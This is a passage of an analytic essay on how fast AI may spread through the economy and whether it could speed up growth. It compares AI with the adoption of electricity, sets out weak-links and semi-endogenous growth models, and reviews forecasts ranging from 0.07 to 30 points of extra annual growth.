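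Surveys of individuals give higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. But Narayanan's slides estimate that generative AI was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of American working hours when about 40 per cent of adults used it. The hours figure is probably out of date, but it suggests that many people who use AI use it for only a small part of their work.

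The next table shows how long each measure would take to reach 50 per cent, first if it spread at electricity's pace and then at the pace of AI use among firms.

| Measure of AI use in the United States | Share | Years to 50 per cent at electricity's pace | Years to 50 per cent at the recent pace among firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, low estimate | 0.5 per cent | 38 | 11 |
| Working hours, high estimate | 3.5 per cent | 24 | 7 |
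| Firms | 18 per cent | 11 | 3 |
| Workers in firms that use AI | 32 per cent | 5 | 1.5 |
| People who use generative AI for work | 41 per cent | 3 | less than 1 |

The share of working hours that involve AI is the closest counterpart to electricity's share of factory power, because both measure how much of the work the technology does. The number of firms using AI is more like the number of factories with electric light. People who expect slow diffusion are right that AI has a long way to go on the hours measure. But if AI use spreads across working hours as fast as it has across firms, half of American working hours would involve AI some time in the 2030s. Adding David's fixed 40-year lag to the early 2020s, when generative AI products first reached a mass market, gives a forecast about three decades later, in the early 2060s.

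Faster adoption changes the size of the effect much less. With a gain of 20 per cent per adopter, adoption at electricity's pace adds at most about 0.6 points a year to growth, and adoption at AI's recent pace adds at most about 2.3. An economy growing at 2 per cent would speed up to a little over 4 per cent for a few years, then slow down as it ran out of new adopters. Growth of 30 per cent would need much larger gains for each adopter, or gains that kept increasing after adoption, and the North Carolina mills offer no precedent for either.

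### Why the missing productivity surge proves little

So far AI has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson observed that American GDP growth was average three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and that unemployment was below 5 per cent. Thompson thinks this fits the view that AI is a normal technology.

The small productivity gain so far fits a slow forecast, but it also fits a much faster one. Narayanan's slides estimate that generative AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. That implies a gain of 25 per cent on the hours that involve AI, so the total is small only because those hours are a small share of all hours worked. An increase of less than 1 per cent, spread over several years, would be very hard to find in GDP statistics, whatever happened next.

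Employment data have the same problem. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work for the AI company micro1, found no difference in American job creation or job losses up to the first quarter of 2026 between industries more and less exposed to language models. In their model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid working hours by 4.6 per cent at once. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a per cent, and the loss disappears after about seven years. They say the data match the model's prediction for gradual adoption, but would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

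*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how people who expect AI to spread slowly point to the lack of productivity gains from it. Those who expect it to spread quickly answer that electricity also showed no gains for decades, and that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did. The lack of gains could also be the early part of a productivity "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips while firms spend money on reorganising, then rises once they finish.

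### Would AI speed up its own adoption?

How far electricity's history applies to AI depends on why factories were slow to electrify. If the main obstacle was supply, as Fiszbein and colleagues think, AI should spread much faster, because its users don't need a new grid. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) attributes AI's rapid uptake partly to people being able to use it on equipment they already have, without special training. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. If the main obstacle was old equipment and old layouts, as David thought, firms' established routines are a similar obstacle for AI.

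The *Anthropic Economic Index report* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both say that Americans have taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. But the *International AI Safety Report* also found that reported use in the United States ranged from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, against fewer than a tenth in many lower-income countries. The sectors and countries with the highest use are as unrepresentative as factories near waterfalls were in 1900, so a national or world average may again lag well behind the places where the technology is most useful.

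Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that AI is spreading unusually fast. In the *Guide* they argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because a company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people in a day without changing how they work. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT added thinking models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1 per cent of users tried them on a given day. They also cite a survey in which the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

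The distinction is sound, and the partly electrified cotton mills support it, but the example of the thinking models counts against it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them. A change to the product removed that barrier without requiring users to learn anything.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sets out the argument that advanced AI could learn on the job, fit itself into an organisation and solve the problems that hold up its own use. An AI system might be able to plan the new layout of a factory, which electric motors could not do. In Davidson's takeoff model, partial automation of cognitive work also speeds up later adoption. If critics of the comparison with steam and electricity are right about this, past diffusion lags are a poor guide to AI once it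 has these abilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the slowest obstacles lie outside the technology, so a better AI system can't remove them. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can cancel out the gains, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more documents. They concede that instant access to AI has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Many forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that it will.

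Another critic, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class. The critic argues that they conclude AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually, which does not follow. A technology can begin slowly and still turn out to be different in kind, much as a new growth mode in Hanson's model starts as a tiny part of the economy. A slow start is therefore weak evidence about how large the eventual change will be.

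New firms may avoid the obstacles that old firms face, as new mills did in North Carolina. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20 per cent in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. But their figures for the computer era suggest that new firms take over slowly. American firms that entered in 1978 or later, soon after the first mass-market personal computers, employed only 42 per cent of workers by 1998.

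## Why has growth not accelerated since about 1900?

American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for a century and a half, even though machines took over much of the work people once did. Economists have two main explanations for why growth did not speed up. One is that richer families stopped having more children, so extra output no longer led to more people to find new ideas. The other is that the tasks machines can't do limit the gains from the tasks they can. Both explanations fit steady growth, but they lead to different forecasts. If the population explanation is right, growth should take off once AI can do people's work, whereas if the remaining tasks limit growth, AI could do a great deal of that work before growth changed much.

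The steady growth has been in the richest countries, above all the United States. Davidson notes that the steadiness is less striking in England or Western Europe as a whole. Growth in world output kept accelerating well after 1900, reaching about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, because population was growing quickly and poorer countries were catching up.

Growth of 2 per cent also has to be fairly recent. Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones), a Northwestern University economist who reviewed Davidson's longer 2021 study, estimates that American income per person is about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. At 2 per cent a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years. If growth had held that rate since before the late eighteenth century, incomes would have started below what people needed to survive. Growth must therefore have accelerated to reach 2 per cent before it stopped accelerating.

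### When extra output stopped producing extra people

Before about 1880, tools, ideas and people were all inputs that grew as output grew. They also had increasing returns. A second identical farm needs its own workers and ploughs, but it can use the same knowledge of crop rotation. Doubling the workers, ploughs and knowledge therefore more than doubles output, provided that land doesn't run short.

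Whether growth accelerates depends on how large a further increase each increase in output produces. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and people invest the same share of it as before. The capital stock eventually rises by 1 per cent too, which adds 0.35 per cent to output if capital accounts for 35 per cent of production. Research spending also rises by 1 per cent. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an earlier estimate that this eventually raises American total factor productivity by about 0.32 per cent. The initial 1 per cent has then led to another 0.67 per cent. The next round is smaller still, and the effect dies away. If the initial 1 per cent led to more than another 1 per cent, each round would be larger than the last and growth would accelerate.

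The test is therefore

share of production from inputs that grow with output + 0.32 > 1

The table applies it to four economies. The 35 per cent for capital is the average for American business since 1950, from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The two figures for land are the rival estimates for pre-industrial England.

| Economy | Share from inputs that grow with output | With 0.32 for ideas | Growth accelerates? |
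|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial, land's weight 0.22 (Allen) | 0.78 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Pre-industrial, land's weight 0.54 (Bouscasse and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.78 | No |
| United States since 1950 | 0.35 | 0.67 | No |
| AI that can replace all labour | 1.00 | 1.32 | Yes |

The fall from the first row to the third illustrates the population explanation. Once families stopped having more children as they got richer, labour no longer counted towards the sum.

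The second row fits the theory poorly. If land mattered as much as Bouscasse and colleagues think, the old loop was too weak to make growth accelerate, unless ideas were much easier to find than they are today. They may well have been, since the figure of 0.32 comes from modern American data. But the dispute over land affects only how well the theory explains the past. The AI row uses neither estimate, and Erdil and Besiroglu say the basic argument would still persuade them even if it explained economic history poorly.

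In the American row, growth would fade without an outside push. In semi-endogenous growth theory, that push comes from the rising number of researchers, which keeps progress steady as ideas get harder to find. With the 0.32 estimate, technology grows about a third as fast as research effort. American business TFP has grown by 1.2 per cent a year since 1950, which would require research effort to grow by 3.75 per cent a year, doubling every 19 years. The population grew much more slowly, so a rising share of people had to go into research.

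That can't continue forever. If research effort grew by only 1 per cent a year, TFP growth would eventually fall to about 0.3 per cent. Davidson therefore finds stagnation highly plausible, as well as explosive growth. In his slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next invention to keep it at 2 per cent for a while longer.

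The evidence for the population explanation is decent but not decisive. The timing fits, but many other things changed in the decades after 1880. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the growth rate of world output stopped rising in the mid-twentieth century as population growth slowed, and that the theory correctly predicts that the fastest long-run growth is around 3 per cent a year. They accept that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get, and that institutions may matter more than any of these factors.

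### How AI could restart the loop

Davidson argues that AI would restore the loop (last row of the table), because a richer economy could buy more AI workers and labour could again grow with output. Growth accelerated when the old loop was working, so Davidson thinks the default expectation should be that it will accelerate under the new one.

Passing the test requires the share of production from inputs that grow with output to exceed 0.68. It is 0.35 now, so by this arithmetic AI would have to take over only the work that earns about a third of all income, or half of what labour earns. This assumes that the work keeps its share of income as AI makes it cheaper, but under the weak-links explanation that share would fall.

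Growth could even become explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that splits its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, with technology held constant. Using American figures, they find that growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

One estimate puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, which is the amount of computing a human brain may do in a year divided by the amount a dollar buys. At that cost, the economy has to invest 20 per cent of its output, about what rich countries already invest. The requirement rises to 32 per cent if an AI worker costs $30,000 and falls to 9 per cent at $5,000.

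The $15,000 covers chips and electricity but not robot bodies, and it assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how little the result depends on new ideas than for estimating when it might happen. Trammell and Korinek reach a compatible conclusion in a review of many such models. Fully automating production would sharply raise growth on its own, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

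### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones thought growth of 30 per cent very unlikely, though he praised Davidson's study. He objected first to using the past tenfold rises in the growth rate as a precedent, because the ratio depends on ancient growth rates that nobody knows well. A rise to 3 per cent is tenfold if growth started at 0.3 per cent, a hundredfold if it started at 0.03 per cent, and infinite if it started at zero. He argued that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

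The forecast depends heavily on whether past rises in growth are measured as ratios or differences. Another tenfold rise would take growth from 3 to 30 per cent a year, whereas another rise of 3 percentage points would take it to 6 per cent, at which output doubles every 12 years.

Davidson agreed that the ratio is sensitive and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. He answered with an imagined debate between two economists in 1600. The first points out that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, so another tenfold rise is possible. The second replies that history shows a rise of only about 0.3 percentage points, and that growth of 3 per cent would be absurdly fast. The first economist, who reasoned from the ratio, would have been right. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of the world economy, which rules out arbitrarily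 low starting points.

The example is a good answer to anyone who dismisses 30 per cent growth because it sounds absurd. It is weaker as evidence for such growth, because it is a single case that Davidson chose knowing how it turned out.

Benjamin Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30 per cent annual growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, though exact compounding gives 700. Since Americans' incomes are now about 100 times starvation level, he concluded that the economy would have to repeat all the gains in human history ten times over. That comparison again depends on how one counts. A hundredfold rise is 6.6 doublings and a 700-fold rise is 9.5, so by that measure the economy would have to repeat its whole history about one and a half times, which would still be extraordinary in 25 years.

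His practical objections don't depend on the arithmetic. Airports and aircraft replaced stables over several generations, and anything far more productive than aircraft would also need new infrastructure. Owners of the old equipment and workers with the old skills would try to block it. Most people live in countries that have not managed to adopt existing technology.

Davidson replied that very large gains might need little new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, against a world average income of about $10,000. Raising everyone to their level would be a hundredfold increase, which takes about 18 years at 30 per cent annual growth. His argument is not very convincing, because the rich spend much of their money on large houses, travel and other people's time, and supplying those to eight billion people would take a lot of construction.

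Davidson's other example, expert services, is stronger. AI systems as good as the best human experts could provide unlimited medical advice, teaching, legal help and business consulting. They could also guide plumbers or factory workers in real time. Skilled workers earn much more than unskilled workers, which suggests that expert guidance is worth a lot. Davidson accepted that such services would become a smaller part of the economy as they became plentiful, but he expected large gains before then.

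The two economists disagree most about what happens when one part of the economy improves very quickly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine harvester. Farming once produced about half of American output, but its share has fallen to a couple of per cent because food became so cheap. Benjamin Jones expects the tasks AI does well to shrink as a share of output in the same way. Self-driving cars would save the driver's labour, but adding more of them would not make the journey faster and might cause more traffic. Going faster requires an invention. AI might help with that too, but inventors need experiments, and some, such as those requiring a larger particle collider, would take years to produce results.

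Benjamin Jones's 2021 claim in the review that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive work has aged badly. In his May 2026 slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than any human on the company's two-hour coding exam. The bottleneck argument doesn't depend on Benjamin Jones's claim, since it concerns what remains after AI has become very good at some things.

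### The arithmetic of weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti turned this argument into a model of the American economy. They call the tasks that limit output weak links, a term that goes back to a 1993 paper by Kremer. Kremer named his theory after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 even though the rest of the shuttle was working.

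How much a weak link holds back growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily people replace one task with another that has become cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, a task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Below 1, people buy more of the cheaper task, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share shrinks.

An elasticity of one half is the easiest case to follow, because tasks then combine like the legs of a journey. Suppose a journey takes 100 minutes and one leg takes 2 of them. If that leg becomes instant, the journey takes 98 minutes, and the traveller can make 100/98, or 1.02, times as many journeys a day. In the same way, if a task earns a share s of all income and becomes infinitely cheap, output rises to

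1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its old level. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

For any other elasticity σ below 1, the formula is

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table gives the result as a multiple of current output. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so nobody invests the extra income or uses it to find new ideas.

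| Work that becomes infinitely cheap | Share of income | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 per cent | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33 per cent | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All work that people do | 67 per cent | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| Nearly everything | 95 per cent | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which implies that automating all cognitive work would bring a gain of 19 per cent, the figure Conversable Economist quotes. Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end.

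The two explanations lead to different forecasts here. Cognitive work earns about a third of income, the share that AI had to take over for growth to start accelerating in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Their sum assumes that the automated work keeps its share of income. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, that share falls towards zero as AI gets cheaper, the sum drops back below 1, and growth does not accelerate.

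The best evidence for a low elasticity comes from computers. Their share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3 per cent, even though firms use vastly more computing than in 2000. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies that estimate the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

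But computers have so far been good at narrow jobs such as calculation and storage. The record of how people respond to cheap calculation does not settle how they would respond if a machine could also do the remaining work.

### How much past growth came from automation?

Simple models of automation predict too much growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, starts from a model by Joseph Zeira in which automation raises capital's share of income. Long-run growth in that model equals the rate of technical progress divided by labour's share. Because automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, the model implies that both growth and capital's share should have kept rising, yet both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century. Weak links can explain this stability. Automating more tasks raises capital's share,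 while better machines on tasks already automated lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

Jones and Tonetti then tried to measure how much automation had contributed. In their model a firm uses a machine for a task as soon as that becomes as cheap as using a worker. The switch itself saves nothing, because on that day the two cost the same. The gain comes later. If a task costs $100 by hand and the machine's cost falls by 3.6 per cent a year after the switch, the task costs about $48 twenty years later. TFP growth is therefore

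growth from people and other sources + capital's share × (how much faster machines improve than people)

For American business since 1950, this comes to −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 per cent a year. People have hardly become better at individual tasks, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the official statistics already remove. Nearly all the growth came from machines improving at a growing number of tasks.

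The list of tasks is the weak point because no statistics exist on which tasks machines took over in which decade. Jones and Tonetti instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list tasks and judge how far each was automated, an approach they call their "heroic measurement". By these estimates, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

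They then calculated growth in a hypothetical economy that stopped automating tasks in 1950 while its existing machines kept improving. Those machines would have earned a shrinking share of income, and at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have disappeared, or 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much.

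The headline estimate has also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half". The March draft gives 87 per cent. Forecasters can fairly say that automation produced about half or more of past American growth, but they cannot claim a precise figure.

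### Simulated growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that output funds research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. This feedback loop speeds up growth, while weak links slow it down.

In one set of simulations, machines improve as fast as they have in American business generally, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in the May slides rises from 2 per cent to about 2.6 per cent around 2060 and 3 per cent around 2080. In the other set, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 4.7 per cent in 2020 to 7.3 per cent in 2030 and 13 per cent in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

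The figures changed with each version.

| Version (2026) | Extra income in 2060, historical pace | Growth in 2040, computer-industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | 19 per cent | – |
| March draft | 13 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| May slides | 15 per cent | 13 per cent |

These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two columns' assumptions. The fast simulation also starts in 2020 with growth at more than twice the actual American rate, a problem it shares with Roodman's curve. Growth has not been that fast, so the simulation's dates are already several years too early.

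If automation continues at its historical pace, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether people eventually hand over every task to machines or keep a few per cent of them for good. Growth explodes about two centuries from now if they hand over every task, but otherwise ends up near 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

What happens in the very long run depends on a single number, which measures the strength of the flywheel. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, and if a shrinking set of tasks always needs people, income per person eventually grows at

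strength × population growth ÷ (1 − strength)

At the historical pace the strength is 0.95, so if population grew by 1 per cent a year, income would eventually grow by 19 per cent a year. At a strength of 0.90, income would eventually grow by 9 per cent a year. Without population growth, income would not grow. This is a semi-endogenous model with weak links added, so the two explanations of steady growth are compatible, and Charles Jones accepts both.

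By Jones and Tonetti's approximation, the strength passes 1 if machines take over 1.8 per cent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7. ChatGPT's answers aren't precise enough to distinguish between those rates. The difference hardly matters for this century because the transition is so slow, but it means the model can't be used to determine whether growth eventually explodes.

At the computer industry's pace, the strength is 2.06. Jones and Tonetti use the formula that gives the date of Roodman's explosion, replacing B with (strength − 1). At the March draft's starting rate of 4.2 per cent, the formula puts the explosion 23 years away, but in the full simulation it takes nearly 40 years. They regard the formula as only a rough guide.

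### Will AI go after the bottlenecks?

Critics mainly object to treating AI as a continuation of past automation. In the model, a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies would have strong reasons to direct research at their bottlenecks, since scarce things fetch high prices. This would shorten the slow tail of tasks in the simulations. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a separate kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly ease the shortage of human labour.

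*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way automation could keep spreading even when tasks depend on one another. Using machines generates data that improve them. Machines for tasks on the verge of automation then improve about as fast as those already in use, so automation continues until capital does all the work. The faster spread outweighs the shrinking economic share of tasks that have become cheap.

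Another objection is that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so it treats a better AI system the same as a better tractor. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research fields that feed into one another. Better software helps chip research, better chips help software research, and the extra output funds more research in both. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

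Davidson and colleagues' result contrasts sharply with the 2 per cent gain from infinite software because they include software's effect on research, while the 2 per cent figure counts software only as something people buy. They find that bottlenecks fail to stop the explosion only if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

Whether research has weak links of its own is therefore a central question. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that the gain from AI in any field of research depends on what share of the research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Software research may have few bottlenecks apart from computing power, whereas cancer researchers have to wait for patients. KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)* presents his broader view that automation always creates bottlenecks that only people can solve. History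 supports this view, but no past machine could be retrained for a new bottleneck as easily as a person could.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes furthest, predicting growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Robots that can do general work as well as a typical person would remove human weak links at once, and the blog expects them around 2030. After that, energy and other physical limits would hold growth back. The 2030 date assumes that rapid gains on cognitive benchmarks will carry over to physical work. Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the American government's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

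Coey and Bayesian Investor both object that the data used to model AI end too early to include much of it. They are right, and the fast simulation only partly makes up for this because it uses the pace of the computer industry, not one measured from AI.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Both camps accept that growth would explode if AI could do every task. The choice between them matters mostly for forecasts of the years when AI can do many tasks but not all. If AI takes over all cognitive work by the mid-2030s but robots lag behind, the population explanation alone implies that growth would be about to accelerate. With weak links and an elasticity of 0.3, output would instead rise by about 19 per cent in total, and growth would not explode until robots caught up. For a forecaster who accepts weak links, the date of an explosion therefore depends much more on when machines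 learn the last tasks than on when AI overtakes people at most tasks.

Growth statistics won't settle the question soon. At the historical pace, the simulated gain in income by 2040 is 3 or 4 per cent over two decades, too small to distinguish from an ordinary run of good years. Growth of 7 per cent in the early 2030s would be strong evidence for the faster path, but the acceleration would already be under way by then.

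The share of income that goes to computing is a more useful indicator. If AI is one more cheap input and production is still limited by its weakest links, that share should fall as AI gets cheaper, as it has since 2000. If AI is replacing labour broadly, the share should keep rising even as prices fall. A brief rise would not be enough to show this, since the internet boom also produced one.

Forecasters could also track how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate the rate at about 1.7 per cent a year for American business and more than 4 per cent for computers, and the rate in software has been rising. If the rate for the whole economy moved from 1.7 towards 4 per cent, forecasters should switch from the slow simulation to the fast one, in which growth exceeds 10 per cent around 2040 rather than in the next century or later. Better measurement would help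 too, because the current figures come from a chatbot's reading of the literature.

Software research is the most direct test of whether AI can get around bottlenecks, because AI is taking over that work first. If progress there speeds up in proportion to the number of AI systems doing the research, the feedback loop is working in at least one field. If it speeds up a little and then stalls while people choose the problems and wait for computing time, bottlenecks still limit progress even where AI is strongest.

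The dangers of AI could grow quickly even if output grows slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten the harms, since someone who wants to break a chain has to damage only one link.

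## How much do current takeoff forecasts depend on history?

Forecasts of AI capabilities hardly use economic history. Forecasts of output use it more, though unevenly. Several economists who expect AI to add about a percentage point a year to growth rely on the history of electricity or the computer, while the forecasts of 18 or 30 per cent growth come from theory.

### Extending AI trends and modelling AI research

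METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes 50% of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Extending this trend takes a few years of test results and no GDP figures.

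The trend covers mainly software tasks with checkable answers. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lists two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. So the trend is a better guide to programming than to most other work.

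Other forecasters model AI doing AI research. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model starts from the computing power needed to train AI that could do every cognitive task, and lets partly automated research speed up later progress. The AI Futures Project's model, a successor to Davidson's, now depends heavily on a single measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

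All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. In August the most bullish of them gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching it before 2029. One new estimate therefore moved the forecast by a year or more.

Recent data have problems too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the number the forecast now depends on.

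### From 0.1 to 30 points of extra growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. If an economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year, an extra 0.1 points would make it 23 per cent larger after ten years, while an extra 30 points would make it 16 times as large.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest, and it is not based on history. He assumes that AI can help with 20 per cent of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Firms save 27 per cent of the labour cost on each. Because labour is only part of total cost, the gain is about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

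Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got 0.68 points a year. They also made forecasts from historical precedents. If AI matches the wave of electrification in 1920s Europe, it adds 1.3 points a year, and if it matches the American digital wave around 2000, it adds 0.8. The choice of precedent changes their forecast by half a point, slightly less than the change from replacing Acemoglu's task estimates with theirs.

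Some forecasters use history only for timing. Goldman Sachs builds its 1.5 points from a count of tasks, and notes that the electric motor and the personal computer gave boosts of about that size. For timing, it assumes that a boom starts around 20 years after a breakthrough, once half of businesses have adopted it. American factories took about twice as long to get half their power from electricity. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, assumes that AI will spread among workers as earlier technologies did.

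At the top of the range, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculate growth of 18 per cent a year if AI can do every task within 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 30 per cent a year by 2035. Both results rely on the loop in which extra output pays for more AI workers.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | What it takes from past technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Nothing directly |
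| Penn Wharton | 0.15 | Speed of adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | Nothing directly |
| Aghion and Bunel, from precedents | 0.8 to 1.3 | The whole figure |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | The delay before the boom |
| Korinek and Suh | About 16 | Nothing directly |
| GATE | About 27 | Nothing directly |

Cunningham enters the last two as 18 and 30, but those are total growth rates, so the table subtracts normal growth.

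GATE's date deserves little weight. The model assumes that a planner invests whatever is best for households in the long run. In 2025 that would have meant investing about $25 trillion in AI, but the five largest American technology investors spent only about $0.45 trillion that year on all their capital projects. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

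AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the spread in forecasts to three assumptions. One is whether AI will be able to do tasks where success is hard to define, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Acemoglu thinks AI will gain little there, while Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale that AI keeps climbing. The article puts the gap between their forecasts at 25-fold, but it divides Korinek's annual rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total. Comparing annual rates gives a gap of about 250-fold. Evidence on whether AI can do these tasks comes from tests of current systems and hardly at all from economic history.

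History matters more for the assumption about friction, meaning how much regulation, liability and habit will hold back a technology that works. The OECD expects a lot of friction, while Goldman Sachs expects investors to overcome it.

The remaining assumption is that AI can automate invention. Sceptics expect a one-off gain, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. Their opponents reply that this precedent doesn't apply if AI can do the research. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found no upturn in scientific productivity. Since then AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, though mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments or clinical trials.

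### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast AI progress and its economic effects separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 3 per cent of the invited experts completed it, although it paid $100 an hour.

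The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the 69 respondents leading economists. This is generous, because only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and the respondents were younger and less cited than the invited economists overall. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, which made little difference.

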